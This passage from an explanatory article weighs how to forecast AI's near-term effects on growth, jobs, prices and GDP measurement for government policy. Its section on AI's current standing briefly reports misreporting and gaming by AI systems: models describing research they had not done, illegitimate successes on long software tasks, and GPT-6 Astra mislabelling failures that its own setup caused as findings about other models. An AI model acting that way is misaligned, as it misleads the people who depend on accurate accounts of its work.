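# Forecasting the near-term economic effects of AI for policy

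## What near-term AI forecasts are about and why governments want them

A near-term economic forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how AI will affect growth, jobs and prices over the next few years. Finance ministries, central banks and labour departments already have to predict what the economy will look like in 2028 or 2030 when they set taxes, spending or interest rates, and AI could now make those predictions badly wrong. Economists make most forecasts of AI's effects, partly from data on what AI can do and who uses it, and partly by asking experts.

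The better-known AI forecasts are timelines, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Near-term economic forecasts mostly concern moderately capable AI, which does or assists with much valuable work but does not surpass people at most tasks. This category includes today's systems and somewhat better ones.

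Forecasts that leave out human-level AI can still imply large economic effects. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that most of the optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies are of this kind. The forecasters treat AI as a technology like the steam engine or the internet, and some still expect it to double productivity growth over a decade. That would mean growth of perhaps 3% a year in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a period), against official long-run forecasts below 2%. None of these forecasters expects 30%. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in about 23 years at 3%, and in under three years at 30%.

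AI that falls between moderately capable systems and superintelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term is a poor basis for forecasts because its definitions vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation, from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters do better to describe what the AI can do.

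### Three scenarios for 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). They wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was and what the economy would look like under it.

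| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants make quick, incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Years of research shrink to months, weeks or days |
| Problem-solving | About half of the freelance software jobs that take a person 8 hours; most customer complaints | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to 5 days; nearly a whole customer-service team's work | No human freelancer outperforms AI at software; the same holds for call-centre, paralegal and clerical work |
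| Creativity | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would take with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning standard |
| Agency | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; planning and booking a family holiday | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets to juggle | Running a film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Robotics | Loading a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | The same chore in any US home at human speed; robotaxis that go wherever a human driver can | Chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world |

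The scenarios describe what AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them for that work. The survey counts a capability as achieved only if the AI can do the task for no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same working time, and typically at least as reliably as people who do it for a living.

By the definition above, the slow and moderate scenarios both describe moderately capable AI. The rapid scenario describes more capable AI that competes with the best human minds and can beat them.

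### Where AI stands in December 2026

No single scenario fits what AI has done so far, and research is the clearest example. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, yet by December 2026 AI systems had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. According to TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science and asked for a finished paper on each, none of the 135 papers met all the conditions, Inc. Russia reports. About 114 failed a check on scientific integrity, most often because the models described work they had not done. That count is rough because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the papers while also being a contestant,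 and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time.

Software looks better, at least on tests. METR, which measures AI by the length of task it can finish, judged in 2026 that leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more about half the time. That exceeds the slow scenario's 8-hour jobs but is well short of almost all jobs of up to five days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises the figures, puts the length at only three or four hours for an 80% success rate. METR also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* covers a more extreme case that Anthropic described, in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a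 working prototype operating system. It is unclear whether a thousand agents working round the clock would pass the survey's cost test.

AI models still fall short on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested them on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider 65% a failed task because someone still has to find and fix every mistake. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard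 Epoch expects of its employees.

This is a little less bleak given that Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and staff had begun giving it to the model. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them well will keep showing failure until AI can do them all.

AI also falls short on other tests of paid work. Google DeepMind and the firm Artificial Analysis worked with experts from 83 occupations to build 200 tasks, each of which would take a specialist three to eight hours. In one, the AI checks drawings of a five-storey building for doors and windows that do not match. The best model, Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard. It measures the share of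 real freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is about six times the original best score, but still far too low for AI to replace freelancers.

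Assessments of AI's creative work and agency vary. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, asked Fable 5.2 for something impressive and got a film, made entirely in code, that he judged to be at the level of a human expert. He then told it to start a business, and it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople and read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concludes that the model is almost AGI but jagged, meaning that it is brilliant at some parts of a job and well behind people at others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a standard test of routine computer use, at about 40 minutes a task. A competent assistant would be expected to do better than that on errands of an hour or less, and the slow scenario requires only that level of ability.

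Robots remain closest to the slow scenario, which describes specific, repetitive factory work. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 did work of this kind when it sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Progress is quick, however. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated two-arm robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

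AI's progress is too uneven for a single label. Roughly, with four years to go, it already exceeds the slow scenario in mathematics and on software tests, and is near or below it wherever reliability matters. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the weaker results on reliability deserve more weight. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on real work, where the tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the test results suggest and are lengthening more slowly. Data on real work is the right evidence for an economic forecast, since employers pay for finished work.

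### The economic measures

Forecasters usually state GDP growth as an annualised rate after inflation. For the five years from 2025 to 2030 the formula is

$$g = \left(\frac{\text{GDP}_{2030}}{\text{GDP}_{2025}}\right)^{1/5} - 1$$

so growth of 2.5% in one year and 2.9% in the next makes 5.47% in total and 2.70% annualised. US growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to the start of 2025, in the data Karger and colleagues gave their respondents. Against this stands the baseline, the central forecast on which an official body builds budgets or decisions. Typical US baselines are 2.0% a year for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

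Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get better technology, but also when they get more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth not explained by more labour or capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. Both measures vary a lot from year to year. In the survey's worked examples, US labour productivity rose 0.9% between 2021 and 2022 and fell 1.4% the year after, while TFP rose 3.8% and then fell 1.1%. An AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point is too small to spot in one year's number, so the survey asks about five-year averages.

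The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that has a job or is looking for one. It was 62.6% in the United States in 2025. AI forecasters like it because unemployment statistics miss people who give up looking for work. For example, a translator who loses her clients and stops searching leaves the labour force and does not count as unemployed.

Exposure is the share of a job's or an economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially. In the most-cited US estimate, from 2023, 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had half or more. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Exposure Scores* that these figures, which policy analysts still rely on, describe a model from early 2023. Diffusion is the spread of a technology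 into use by firms, workers and households, and it can trail exposure by years.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim "AI will soon do most legal work, so lawyers will lose their jobs, so we need a basic income" combines three forecasts. Karger and colleagues separate such claims into questions about how capable AI will become, how that level of capability will affect growth, work and inequality, and which policies would be best given those effects.

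Knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict its effects on the economy. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) arranges the steps from one to the other as a waterfall: what AI can do, how much it speeds up the people who use it, who adopts it, what they use it for, and only then changes in hiring and wages. Each step can be slow. Sarma and colleagues note that factories began installing electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads much faster. Because of such delays, they say, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

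Policy depends on budgets and priorities as well as on forecasts. Two finance ministers who accept the same forecast of job losses can still disagree about how much to spend on retraining.

Forecasters can separate the first two questions by distinguishing unconditional from conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast takes into account everything the forecaster believes, including doubts about whether AI will improve at all. A conditional forecast covers only what happens if a stated scenario comes true. Suppose two economists disagree about growth in 2030. If their conditional forecasts for the moderate scenario match, their disagreement is about how AI will develop. Different conditional forecasts would mean they disagree about economics.

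### Why governments need an answer now

Governments have to set budgets before the debate over AI's economic effects is settled. Expected tax revenue depends on expected growth, and central banks set interest rates to influence inflation and employment a year or two ahead. If AI raises productivity, a government can afford more than its baseline forecast implies. If AI puts people out of work, benefit spending rises and income tax revenue falls, possibly in the same year.

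Governments would need forecasts even if they waited to react to AI's economic effects. They would need to know which statistics are leading indicators (those that move before the change they want to detect) and which are lagging indicators (those that move after it). They could also agree on a trigger, a threshold in a published statistic that puts a pre-agreed policy into effect, such as longer unemployment benefits once joblessness in some group passes a stated level. Choosing the statistic and the threshold also requires a forecast.

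AGI timelines are little help for near-term policy, because even with a perfect date for AGI, a treasury would still lack an estimate of next year's payroll taxes. Timelines are also plentiful and change a great deal. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The forecast can also move later, as it did between February and April 2025, when it slipped from March 2030 to November 2032, according to AEI.

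In October 2025, after an AI conference called The Curve, Cunningham complained that many people publish AI timelines but far fewer publish forecasts of how AI will affect GDP, employment, wages or asset prices. He compared the situation to early 2020, when governments considering a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one, including how people would change their behaviour on their own.

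The forecasts Cunningham did find clustered at two extremes. Prominent academic estimates effectively assumed that AI would not improve. At the other extreme, he knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI. In one, GDP triples over 15 years while wages rise a little and then collapse. In the other, AI automates everything by 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. Almost nobody had covered the middle case, in which AI keeps improving for several years and people still do most of the work, though this is the case a finance ministry is most likely to face before its next budget. As a cheap remedy, Cunningham suggested paying a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write very explicit five-page forecasts and giving prizes for the best.

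## Choosing a quantity to forecast

A precise number can still be a bad choice of what to forecast. Suppose someone predicted in October 2025 that more than 15% of American firms would be using AI by the end of the year. The Census Bureau's figure was then about 10%. In November it jumped to 17%, and the forecast would have come true, because the bureau had reworded its question. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) explains that the bureau had been asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and now asked about AI in any business function.

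### Five tests for a target

1. Somebody publishes the number regularly. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covers at least 300,000 firms, but it includes AI questions only in some years, and the answers are about two years old when they come out.
2. A clear rule settles the forecast. The rule has to name the series, the date and the release, because agencies revise their figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, normally reopens the latest five years in each annual update, according to BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023).
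3. The number moves soon after AI starts to have an effect.
4. A forecaster can attribute a change in the number to AI. This is harder than it sounds. Goldschlag notes that employment could fall in occupations exposed to AI because the same occupations allow more working from home.
5. A different value would change somebody's decision. If a finance ministry would write the same budget whether the number came out at 1% or 3%, it does not need the forecast.

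The tests for speed and usefulness favor different quantities. Cunningham's waterfall runs from AI capability through uplift to workers, adoption and usage to economic effects. The early measures change first and have an obvious connection to AI, but a model's higher test score does not in itself raise anyone's living standards. Wages and employment matter directly to people, but they change late and for many reasons besides AI.

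*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three researchers at the Federal Reserve, has the best collection of public data for the United States. It groups its series under capabilities and costs, firm investment and adoption, and productivity and labour, which is roughly Cunningham's order. Anyone can download the figures in a spreadsheet.

### From capability to jobs

The Federal Reserve list starts with METR's measure of task length. METR records how long software tasks take human experts, has AI models attempt them, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The main figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the data the Federal Reserve published with the note, it rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Few economic statistics grow fifteenfold in two years,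 and only better AI can explain the change.

The measure covers only software and machine learning, however, and leaves out cost. Soto and colleagues describe two costs that can keep a firm from using a capable model. One is the fixed cost of fitting AI into the firm's systems, which nobody can observe directly. The other is the cost of running the model, which analysts can track through the prices of its inputs. The list therefore includes the cost of AI chips per unit of computing and Korean export prices for memory chips, since two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory.

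OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a wider range of work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wage bills, drawn from nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, each of which takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

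The tasks behind that score are easier than a real job, so it doesn't measure the share of the work that AI can do. Each prompt contains everything the AI needs to know, whereas working out what a client wants is often a large part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require tacit knowledge, confidential data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Forecasts of the score are also hard to settle, because expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues expect to add tasks and say they could replace the human baseline with a stronger model, so a forecast has to specify the version of the benchmark.

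Capability is worth measuring. New technologies spread slowly, so adoption rates and GDP are lagging indicators, while a capability test provides evidence before firms adopt the technology. The same delay makes capability a weak basis for a budget, because a test score doesn't show whether the economic effects will arrive in two years or twenty.

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do across the whole labour market, but they depend heavily on who does the scoring. For the 2023 estimates, people and a language model judged exposure from task descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, without watching anyone do the tasks. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with three newer models as judges, the average exposure score varied by a factor of 3.6 between models. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs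 that mix mental and physical work.

A single exposure score also predicts little. Lund and colleagues cite Frank and colleagues (2025), who compared a decade of exposure measures and found that many barely agreed with one another and some were negatively correlated. A combination of five explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Exposure is a poor quantity to forecast because nobody publishes it regularly and its value depends on the rater. It is more useful for sorting occupations or industries into groups, so that a forecaster can predict how much the groups will diverge. Even then, it is wise to check that the result holds with several scores.

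Uplift, the improvement in people's work when they use AI, is the quantity that can be attributed to AI most confidently, because researchers can measure it with a randomised trial that gives the tool to some workers and withholds it from others. But no statistical agency runs these trials on a schedule, and the Federal Reserve spreadsheet has no uplift series. Trials also tend to measure single tasks. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 10% faster, the saving is less than 3% of the week, and even that is lost if the code then waits for someone to review it. Uplift would be a much better target if somebody committed to rerunning the same trial every year with the newest models.

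The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a good regular source of data on AI adoption. The bureau samples about 1.2 million firms and publishes results every two weeks, less than a month after collecting them. Only 10% to 15% of the firms it contacts respond, so figures for small groups of firms are noisy. The bureau also withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

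A forecast of adoption also has to name the survey that will measure it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, but that 41% of individuals in a different survey said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap is probably because most firms are small and larger firms use AI more. Some employees will also use AI without their firm knowing. Neither rate measures how much people use AI, so a business that drafted one letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that rebuilt its call centre around AI.

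Usage data fill in some of that detail. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts large numbers of conversations with Claude by job task, so it can show a new use of AI within weeks. But it covers only one company's customers. If programmers moved from Claude to a competitor, the index would show a fall in coding even if programmers as a whole were using AI more. The company can also change its categories or stop publishing. Official data on what firms spend on AI would help. The Census Bureau planned a question on this for the 2025 round of its annual economic survey, but by mid-2026 it had released the survey's results only for 2023.

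Cunningham's favourite metric is how fast technical efficiency improves, for example in transistor density, corn yields or file compression. Many of these measures have improved steadily for decades. If AI becomes useful to engineers and scientists, the measures should start improving faster, before employment changes. They are good quantities to forecast because they are unambiguous and important to the economy. The broad dataset he cites covers 53 technologies but stops in 2013, so a forecaster would need to have it updated.

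Investment is the first economic effect to appear. Spending on data centre construction is a leading indicator of demand for computing, since builders put up the shell before anyone installs the servers. It is less clear how much other investment is for AI. The official series for computers includes ordinary office machines, and the capital spending of big technology firms covers much besides AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Heavy investment is also evidence only of what firms expect to sell.

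### Unemployment or participation

Finance and labour ministries care most about jobs, and the choice of statistic can hide AI's effect on them. In a town of 100 adults where 60 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, the participation rate is 63%. The unemployment rate is 4.8% (3 out of 63), because it counts only people in the labour force. If two people lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for work, the unemployment rate rises only to 4.9% (3 out of 61), while the participation rate falls to 61%.

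| | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.8% | 63% | 60% |
| Both look for new work | 7.9% | 63% | 58% |
| Both give up looking | 4.9% | 61% | 58% |

When people lose their jobs and keep looking for work, the unemployment rate rises and the participation rate stays the same. If they stop looking, participation falls and unemployment hardly changes. A forecast should therefore cover both rates, or use the share of adults with a job, which falls in either case.

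Participation also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement and longer education. Soto and colleagues reduce this problem by following people aged 25 to 54 separately, and they track 20- to 24-year-olds because AI may take over the tasks that firms give beginners. Early evidence suggests that firms respond to AI by hiring fewer young people rather than by laying people off, so job openings may fall before layoffs rise. The data file gives openings for the information sector, but many programmers work in professional and technical services, so a forecaster should include that sector too.

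The US unemployment and participation figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of more than 65,000 households. The survey is timely and consistent but has no questions about AI. Goldschlag warns that it is also too small for narrow groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. A forecast target based on official figures therefore has to use broader groups, in which any effect of AI will be more diluted.

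### Why GDP can mislead

GDP is the most familiar target and the one budgets depend on, but AI exposes a weakness in how statisticians calculate its growth. An economy that makes only food and AI services illustrates the problem.

| | Food | AI services | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 units at $1 | 10 units at $1 | $100 |
| Year 2 | 90 units at $1 | 100 units at $0.10 | $100 |

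To measure real growth, meaning growth after removing price changes, statisticians value both years' output at the same prices. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $190, which is growth of 90%. At the new prices, output rises from $91 to $100, which is growth of about 10%. The results differ only because a unit of AI services is worth as much as a unit of food at the old prices and a tenth as much at the new prices.

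BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, known as the Fisher index. With *p* for prices, *q* for quantities and sums over all goods, the formula is

$$Q^F_t = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_{t-1}q_t}{\sum p_{t-1}q_{t-1}} \times \frac{\sum p_t q_t}{\sum p_t q_{t-1}}}$$

which here gives the square root of 1.90 × 1.099, or growth of about 45%. BEA calculates this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, a method called chaining. It adopted chaining in 1996, after falling computer prices had made a fixed set of old prices exaggerate growth, as Steindel, in *Chain-weighting*, described at the time.

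Chaining helps, but two economies that start and finish in the same place could still report different growth if the change happens at different speeds. If the AI price fell by the same total amount in two equal steps over two years, and the quantity rose correspondingly, the chained index would show total growth of about 31%. With many small steps, it would approach 26%.

Goods that become very cheap also lose weight in GDP. If the price of AI fell tenfold again while use only doubled, AI would make up about 2% of spending, and doubling its use once more would add only about 2% to GDP. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. One commenter there defends the official method as accurate over short periods, because people buy a good until one more unit is worth roughly its price. Both points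 are sound, so GDP is safer for forecasting the next few years than for comparisons across decades.

Total spending in the example stays at $100, so a 10% sales tax would collect $10 in both years even though real GDP grows 45%. A treasury that relied on real growth alone would greatly overestimate its revenue, so it should also forecast GDP in current prices.

All this assumes that statisticians recorded the fall in the AI price correctly, which is difficult when the product keeps improving. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the price of AI output of a given quality falls about 94% a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model at each level of test performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and accounts for answers getting longer. Official agencies consider quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year unusually large, even in computing.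 If the agency in the example recorded a 25% fall instead of the true 90%, measured growth would be about 3%.

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate the size of the US AI sector, which they define as the value that AI computing creates. In dollars it grew about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025, to around $250 billion. After their quality adjustment it grew about 2,600% a year. The larger figure is unsuitable for a budget because it rests on the assumption that models with the same test scores are worth the same to users, a link Korinek and McKelvey call uncertain. They calculate that the quality gains would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, and only if every improvement had passed straight through to final goods. They do not claim that headline GDP is far wrong today. They propose a satellite account, a separate set of official tables for AI published alongside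 GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that the latest international accounting standard already lists AI as a distinct asset, though valuing it remains difficult.

AI can also be missing from GDP because of who buys it. GDP includes only final goods, to avoid counting the flour as well as the bread. If food producers bought all the AI services in the example, GDP would consist of food alone, and growth would be zero unless the AI helped them make more food.

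GDP also mostly leaves out free AI services. If the provider gave away another 50 units, GDP would stay the same, however much people enjoyed them. The GDP-B project, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, tries to estimate the missing benefit with surveys that ask how much money people would want in return for giving up a free product. If the users in the example wanted $15, that would be the estimate. The answers are useful evidence about welfare, but they don't measure income that governments can tax.

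Imported chips create the opposite error. If the economy imports $20 of AI chips, investment rises by $20, but statisticians subtract the $20 of imports, so GDP is unchanged. A headline about AI investment would still show $20 of new activity. Soto and colleagues correct for this by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting an estimate of net imports. Their results vary a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. Forecasters therefore need to state whether their estimate of AI's contribution to growth allows for imports.

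Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, raises a deeper problem that better data could not fix. In one example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and performances grow 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as they get enough to eat, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls towards 1%. Trammell argues that, over 20 years or more, the future with slower GDP growth could easily be the better one.

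He accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well within one country over short periods. Korinek similarly says in Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026) that year-to-year changes in GDP are still a good indicator because the things GDP omits change slowly. Real GDP is a reasonable target for a forecast of the next three to five years, provided the forecaster does not treat it as a measure of AI progress.

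Productivity figures have the same problems because they are calculated partly from GDP. They are more useful for comparing sectors. Soto and colleagues track labour productivity separately for highly exposed industries, such as information and finance, and less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. A widening gap would be early evidence of an AI effect, though the exposed industries might have pulled ahead without AI.

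### Scoring the candidates

No single target passes all five tests, so a forecaster does better to choose two and link them with a conditional forecast. For example, a forecaster could estimate what unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds will be a year later if the Census survey shows 40% of firms using AI at the end of 2028. Forecasters could tell fairly early from the adoption figure whether the scenario is coming true, and a labour ministry would act on the unemployment figure.

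The table lists candidates roughly in the order of Cunningham's waterfall, and the scores assume that the forecast names the exact series and release.

| Target | Regular release | Clear rule | Quick to move | Attributable to AI | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| GDPval score | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Exposure score | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
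| Uplift in a repeated trial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Share of firms using AI (Census) | Yes | Yes, if the wording stays the same | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Usage by job task (Anthropic) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Technical efficiency growth | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Data centre construction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Job openings in exposed sectors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
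| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Participation, ages 25 to 54 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Productivity gap between high- and low-exposure sectors | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Real GDP growth | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

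## Measuring what AI has done to the economy so far

AI affects the economy through two channels that forecasters have to keep separate. Technology companies are building data centres, which adds to demand for chips, electricity and construction workers as soon as they spend the money. Firms and workers are also using AI, which may raise output per hour or let firms employ fewer people. Data centre construction pushes prices up now, but the use of AI should eventually push them down by making things cheaper to produce.

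As of late 2026, US statistics clearly show the boom in data-centre construction but little of the effect of using AI. Forecasters who treat growth from that construction as evidence that AI has made workers more productive will start from the wrong baseline.

### The data-centre boom

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to invest $720 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres, according to AP's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). Companies have announced data-centre plans worth roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor cited in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, documents the same surge in investment and reports that the companies that make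 AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

The boom's contribution to growth is harder to measure. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary for US central bankers, estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to GDP growth in early 2026, just short of the peak during the 1999 technology boom. That is a large contribution for an economy that usually grows 2% to 2.5% a year.

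One point probably overstates what AI added. The figure includes all business spending on information-processing equipment, software and research, even office laptops and payroll programs, and it does not subtract imported chips. Soto and colleagues describe a way to exclude ordinary spending such as laptops, by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting only the spending above it. This method becomes less reliable each year because other things also push spending away from the old trend.

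Even a perfect count would not show how much the economy would have grown without the AI boom. The economist Jason Furman, quoted by AI Data & Analytics Network, reasons that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. He guesses, very roughly, that this extra growth would have made up for about half of what the boom contributed. That would reduce the one-point figure to a net effect of perhaps half a point.

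### Chips, laptops and inflation

Prices give the clearest evidence of the building boom. Data centres use so many memory chips that JPMorgan Chase economists expected some types to cost up to five times as much by the end of 2026 as in 2024, AP reported in July. Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25% and blamed the cost of memory. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox console by $100 for the same reason.

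Such increases affect overall inflation more than the size of these products' share in household budgets might suggest. If the affected goods make up 2% of household spending and their prices rise 25%, they add half a percentage point to inflation:

$$0.02 \times 25\% = 0.5\%$$

Many economists expected AI investment to add about half a percentage point to core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, by the end of 2026. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the price effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation, which covers everything households buy.

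They are less sure about software, which has also become more expensive. Part of the increase may reflect new AI features. If a spreadsheet program costs 10% more because it now includes an AI assistant, some of that 10% pays for a better product and shouldn't count as inflation.

A one-off jump in chip prices also drops out of the inflation rate after a year, even if chips stay expensive. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, expects the pressure to ease as chipmakers expand, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long memory prices will keep rising, because the current level is a poor guide to inflation in 2028. Tariffs and the war with Iran raised prices over the same period, so the published inflation rate alone doesn't show AI's share.

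### How many firms and workers use AI

Published figures for AI adoption in 2026 range from about a quarter to two thirds, mostly because the surveys ask different questions of different groups. The Census Bureau's latest result is roughly one US business in four, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two thirds used generative AI. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies see any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

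| Survey | Who counts | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | About 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | Daily use at work | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies in its survey | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Genre and Parpais | French firms with 20 or more employees | Any use of generative AI, including experiments | About 67% |

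As with the 2025 figures, the gap between the shares of firms and workers using AI comes partly from firm size. An invented economy with 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 95 shows how large that effect can be. If 18 of the small firms and 7 of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 25% of firms, but those firms employ 755 of the 1,400 workers, or 54%. In real economies, many people in AI-using firms never use it, while others use it without their employer's support. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that in Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers in exposed jobs had still used a chatbot at work.

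The French survey left out shops, wholesalers and firms with fewer than 20 employees. Larger firms use AI more, and more than four fifths of French firms with at least 500 employees used it, so the French result doesn't mean that French firms are far ahead of American ones.

Most firms that have adopted AI use it lightly. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most US firms use it either not very intensively or not at all. In a survey of French firms, 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. These made up about a fifth of all the firms surveyed. The best measure for estimating economic effects would be the share of working hours in which people use AI. Money and Banking cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that put this share between 1.3% and 5.4% in late 2024. That range is wide, and the estimate is already two years old.

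### Young workers in exposed jobs

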